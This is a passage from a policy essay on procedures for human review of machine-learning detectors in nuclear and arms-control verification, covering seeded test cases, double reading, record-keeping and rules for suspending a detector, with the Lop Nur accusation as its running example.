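The reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the detector's score. If reviewers receive only flagged images, they already know what the detector concluded about each one. The stack of 600 therefore contains 300 flagged images, 290 that raised no alarm and ten seeded ones, in random order and without labels.

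The evidence for this step comes from other fields. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with advice from an AI system. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Reading first therefore reduces over-trust but can lead people to reject good advice. A regime can limit that risk by sending any image flagged by either the person or the detector at least as far as the second reading.

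A threshold that favours false alarms puts 300 flagged images in the stack instead of the original threshold's 100, which adds about 17 hours for each reader. The extra alarms are accepted because Sandia found that people reject a false alarm more easily than they find an unmarked target. Gastelum and colleagues expect ordinary office practice to handle the extra alarms, because an unsure analyst will ask a colleague or pass the case to someone more senior. They add that a novice learns from having a false alarm explained. Both points are plausible, but Gastelum and colleagues tested neither.

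**Seeded trials of reviewers.** Airport X-ray machines have long inserted images of fictional weapons into scans of real bags, then shown screeners whether they caught them. Ten seeded violations a month would serve the same purpose here. Reviewers would also see a violation in about one of every 55 images, instead of one in about 600. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people better at finding rare ones afterwards.

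After three months, a reviewer who had caught 24 of 30 seeded violations would have an estimated detection rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 61 to 92 per cent. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped looking, but not to rank reviewers. The estimate can also be too high, since seeded violations may be easier to detect than real ones. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, when projected images were routine, though some of the items were on people's bodies, where projected images would not have helped.

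A seeded alarm must never go beyond the analysts reviewing it, because others could mistake it for a real one. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on the live screens of the American missile warning system and looked like a Soviet attack. A supervisor should hold a sealed list of the seeded alarms and remove them before anyone else receives the results.

A second reader reviews the same cases without knowing what the first one wrote. If each finds 70 per cent of violations and their errors are independent, at least one of them will find 91 per cent, but both will find only 49 per cent. Either reader should therefore be able to send a case forward, with a third person settling disagreements. The best evidence for this comes from breast screening, where Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled the published studies in 2008 and found that two readers with an arbiter detected more cancers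 than one reader and recalled fewer healthy women. Inspectorates already apply the idea to samples, which the OPCW sends to at least two laboratories. But image analysts trained in the same office will share more mistakes than two laboratories do.

### Checking data that raised no alarm

Reviewing alarms can never reveal a miss, so someone also has to examine data that triggered no alarm. At the test-ban organisation, for example, analysts correct the software's draft list of events and also search the recordings themselves. According to Kitov, only about 60 per cent of the events in the final bulletin start from the automatic list, so analysts who checked only that list would miss up to four events in ten. He also describes experiments in which cross-correlation added 50 to 70 per cent more events that passed expert review.

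Random checks work well for seismic events, which are common, but very badly for violations, which are rare. In the satellite example, checking a random sample of 3,000 images that raised no alarm and finding no violations would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that no more than 0.1 per cent of such images contain one. That limit still allows about ten missed violations a month when only one occurs, so a detector that missed every violation could easily pass the check.

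An inspecting party should therefore choose most of the 290 unflagged images deliberately. It could take 100 from just below the threshold, 100 from places where a violation would matter most, and 90 at random in case both choices are wrong. Some of the ten seeds should be violations that the detector is known to miss. Once or twice a year, analysts could also reprocess a whole region with a different method, as Kitov did. This takes mostly computing time until analysts have to check the results.

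### Another sensor, an explanation and a visit

Perhaps ten cases a month would remain after both readings. Analysts would then look for a different kind of physical evidence, which also makes deception harder. Rodgers and Bermudez did this for Lop Nur by comparing satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, and saw no significant change. This result neither supports nor disproves the accusation, because China could have used another part of a very large site, or a tunnel without visible traces.

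Evidence from different sensors can also conflict. In 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer argued from radioactive gases and particles that North Korea had tested a weapon in 2010, but the later seismic study found that the disputed event that year was more likely an earthquake. A review procedure needs a rule for such cases. The safest is to record the conflict and leave the alarm open, because dismissing an alarm for lack of a second signal would reward states for hiding that signal.

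A request for explanation takes little effort and can end a case quickly if the state has a good answer. The test-ban treaty, once in force, would give a state 48 hours to reply. Without a deadline, this step can drag on. Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, relays a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026 that American officials had asked China in confidential talks to respond to the accusations, more than six years after the event. Asking also reveals what the inspecting party can see, so it should come after the desk review has removed the weakest cases.

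Access to the site gives the strongest evidence, but only for a while. The radioactive gases that inspectors would look for decay within weeks or months. The gamma-ray method of de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues is meant for measurements a month to a year after a test, and they treat 1 g to 100 kg of TNT as the most relevant range of yields. The alleged explosion is now too old for this method and was probably too large. Less than a ten-billionth of the niobium-95 that such a model relies on would remain. Caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, would still show that fission had occurred, but not precisely when.

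No treaty in force lets anyone demand such a visit to China. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports informal, preliminary talks about letting each side see the other's nuclear sites. One of its sources said that Chinese officials first suggested visits to laboratories, and that the United States would be open to including test sites. A tour arranged by the host is much weaker than an inspection because the host decides what visitors see.

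### Who makes the finding

Panda and McKeon divide nuclear verification into two kinds. The IAEA checks what happens inside a state, while under arms control treaties the parties judge each other's behaviour. Who can turn evidence into a finding depends on which kind applies.

| Regime | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA Board of Governors, 35 states | Majority vote |
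| Chemical weapons ban | Executive Council, 41 states, or the conference of all parties | Two-thirds on matters of substance |
| Bilateral treaties | Each party for itself | None; a joint commission can discuss |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | Each party for itself; a council of 51 states can order an inspection | 30 votes for an inspection |

In safeguards, inspectors and the Director General report what they found, and the Board decides what it means. The Board can act when the agency is unable to verify that no material was diverted, without proof that the state built a weapon. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Much of the case concerned uranium particles that inspectors had collected at undeclared places and that Iran had failed for years to explain credibly. Inspectors might visit such a place because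 a detector gave an image of it a high score, but the score would be a poor substitute for the particles as evidence.

The chemical weapons ban similarly separates fact-finding from politics. Investigators who named the Syrian air force as responsible for attacks in 2017 used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than criminal proof. They combined samples, witness accounts, munition remnants and flight records. In 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15. The treaty also lets a state demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Apparently, no state has ever demanded such an inspection.

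Bilateral treaties have no outside authority to rule on disputes between the parties. The United States declared in 2014 that Russia had violated the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, Russia denied it, and the treaty ended five years later with the dispute unresolved. The accusation against China is likewise one government's conclusion, and neither the CTBTO nor anyone else has the authority to confirm or overturn it.

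None of these bodies has a rule on how much weight to give a model's output. A sensible rule would let an alarm justify further investigation. A finding would require people to confirm the alarm with evidence that does not come from the model. An exception might be reasonable for gamma spectra from an agreed instrument that both sides had certified.

### Records

Someone who took no part in the decision should be able to reconstruct from the record why an alarm became an accusation or went no further. The record should contain the raw data with a hash, the model version, the threshold and score, each reader's judgement and when it was written, and every other source analysts consulted, including those that showed nothing.

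The public statements about Lop Nur show why timing matters. On 6 February the CTBTO said it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February, after Yeaw had given an exact time, it described two small events. The two CTBTO statements are compatible, since a signal can be too weak to count as consistent with anything. But outsiders can't tell whether analysts had already examined those signals or found them only after learning the time, and a suspicious government could interpret the change either way.

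Records must also show how much data people examined. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts saw more and more suspicious lorry movements in satellite images of suspected chemical weapons sites. The official commission that reviewed the intelligence failure concluded in 2005 that the increase might have come from the United States taking more pictures. If a log lists alarms but not the number of images examined, its readers could likewise mistake an increase in images for an increase in activity.

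### The inspected state's right to object

Safeguards agreements require the Board to give a state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it before making a finding. When the alarm comes from a machine-learning detector, the state should receive the original data, the score, and the measured error rates for that type of site, and should be able to submit harmless cases that produce the same score. If a state can show that ten ordinary warehouses also score 0.95, the alarm becomes much weaker evidence of a violation.

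Giving the accused state the detection model would make it easier for that state to check the alarm, but a cheating state could use the model to practise evading detection. A panel of outside experts could instead run the state's test images in private and report the scores. Seismic data need less secrecy, which is why NORSAR could check the American claim about China within two days. An innocent state often has the best evidence. China could publish recordings from its own stations near Lop Nur, which would probably be far clearer than recordings made 720 km away. Doing so might reveal how well China monitors its neighbours.

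### Suspending a detector

The parties should agree in advance when to stop using a detector, because any decision to suspend it after an accusation will look political. They could base the decision on how many seeded violations the detector misses, meaning violations that testers plant to check it. If testers plant 30 each quarter and the detector should catch 90 per cent, the parties could suspend it after seven or more misses in a quarter. A detector that still caught 90 per cent would fail this test about once in ten years. If its detection rate had fallen to 70 per cent, it would have an 84 per cent chance of failing in any given quarter.

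A sharp change in the number of alarms should also prompt a review of the detector. If it averages 300 alarms a month, chance alone would rarely take the count outside 250 to 350. A fall matters as much as a rise because it may mean that the detector is missing activity it used to detect. Use of the detector should stop immediately if there is suspected tampering, a new sensor or an unapproved update.

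Suspending a detector is also risky, because a state could stage harmless activity to trigger false alarms and then cheat while the detector is off. The inspecting party needs a fallback, such as running the previous version of the model and having people examine every image of the most important sites. It should also review every open case that relied on the faulty detector and notify any state it has already questioned in those cases.

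### How much people should read

The argument for automation is that there is too much imagery for people to read. Reading one square kilometre takes perhaps five seconds if it is empty. At that rate, a single day's coverage of a country of a million square kilometres would take about 1,400 hours, or 174 people working eight-hour shifts. No inspectorate could hire that many, and tired readers would miss a great deal. Without a detector, most of these images would go unread, so even a detector that missed many violations would find some that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

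Others argue that some errors are too serious to leave to a filter. A false accusation can destroy an agreement or help to justify an attack, and a miss can let a state acquire a weapon. A person who reads only what the detector selects has no independent view and can't explain to the accused state why the other images did not matter. They conclude that people should read everything, and that a regime that can't do this should cover less ground.

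It is practical for analysts to read every image of known sites. At five minutes each, the 10,000 monthly images in the example would take 833 hours, which is work for fewer than six analysts. Serious errors would still occur, since people misread the lorries in Iraq without using a model. But the regime would no longer miss activity just because a detector had a blind spot.

Researchers have tested a compromise at scale in medicine. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and all others to one. The radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard double reading, and did 44 per cent less reading. The software was trained on far more confirmed cases than any detector of covert weapons work will have. But an inspecting party could divide its work similarly. Two people could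 read every image of a declared or suspected site, one could read the images that a detector ranks highest elsewhere, and software alone could check the empty land that people would otherwise never see.
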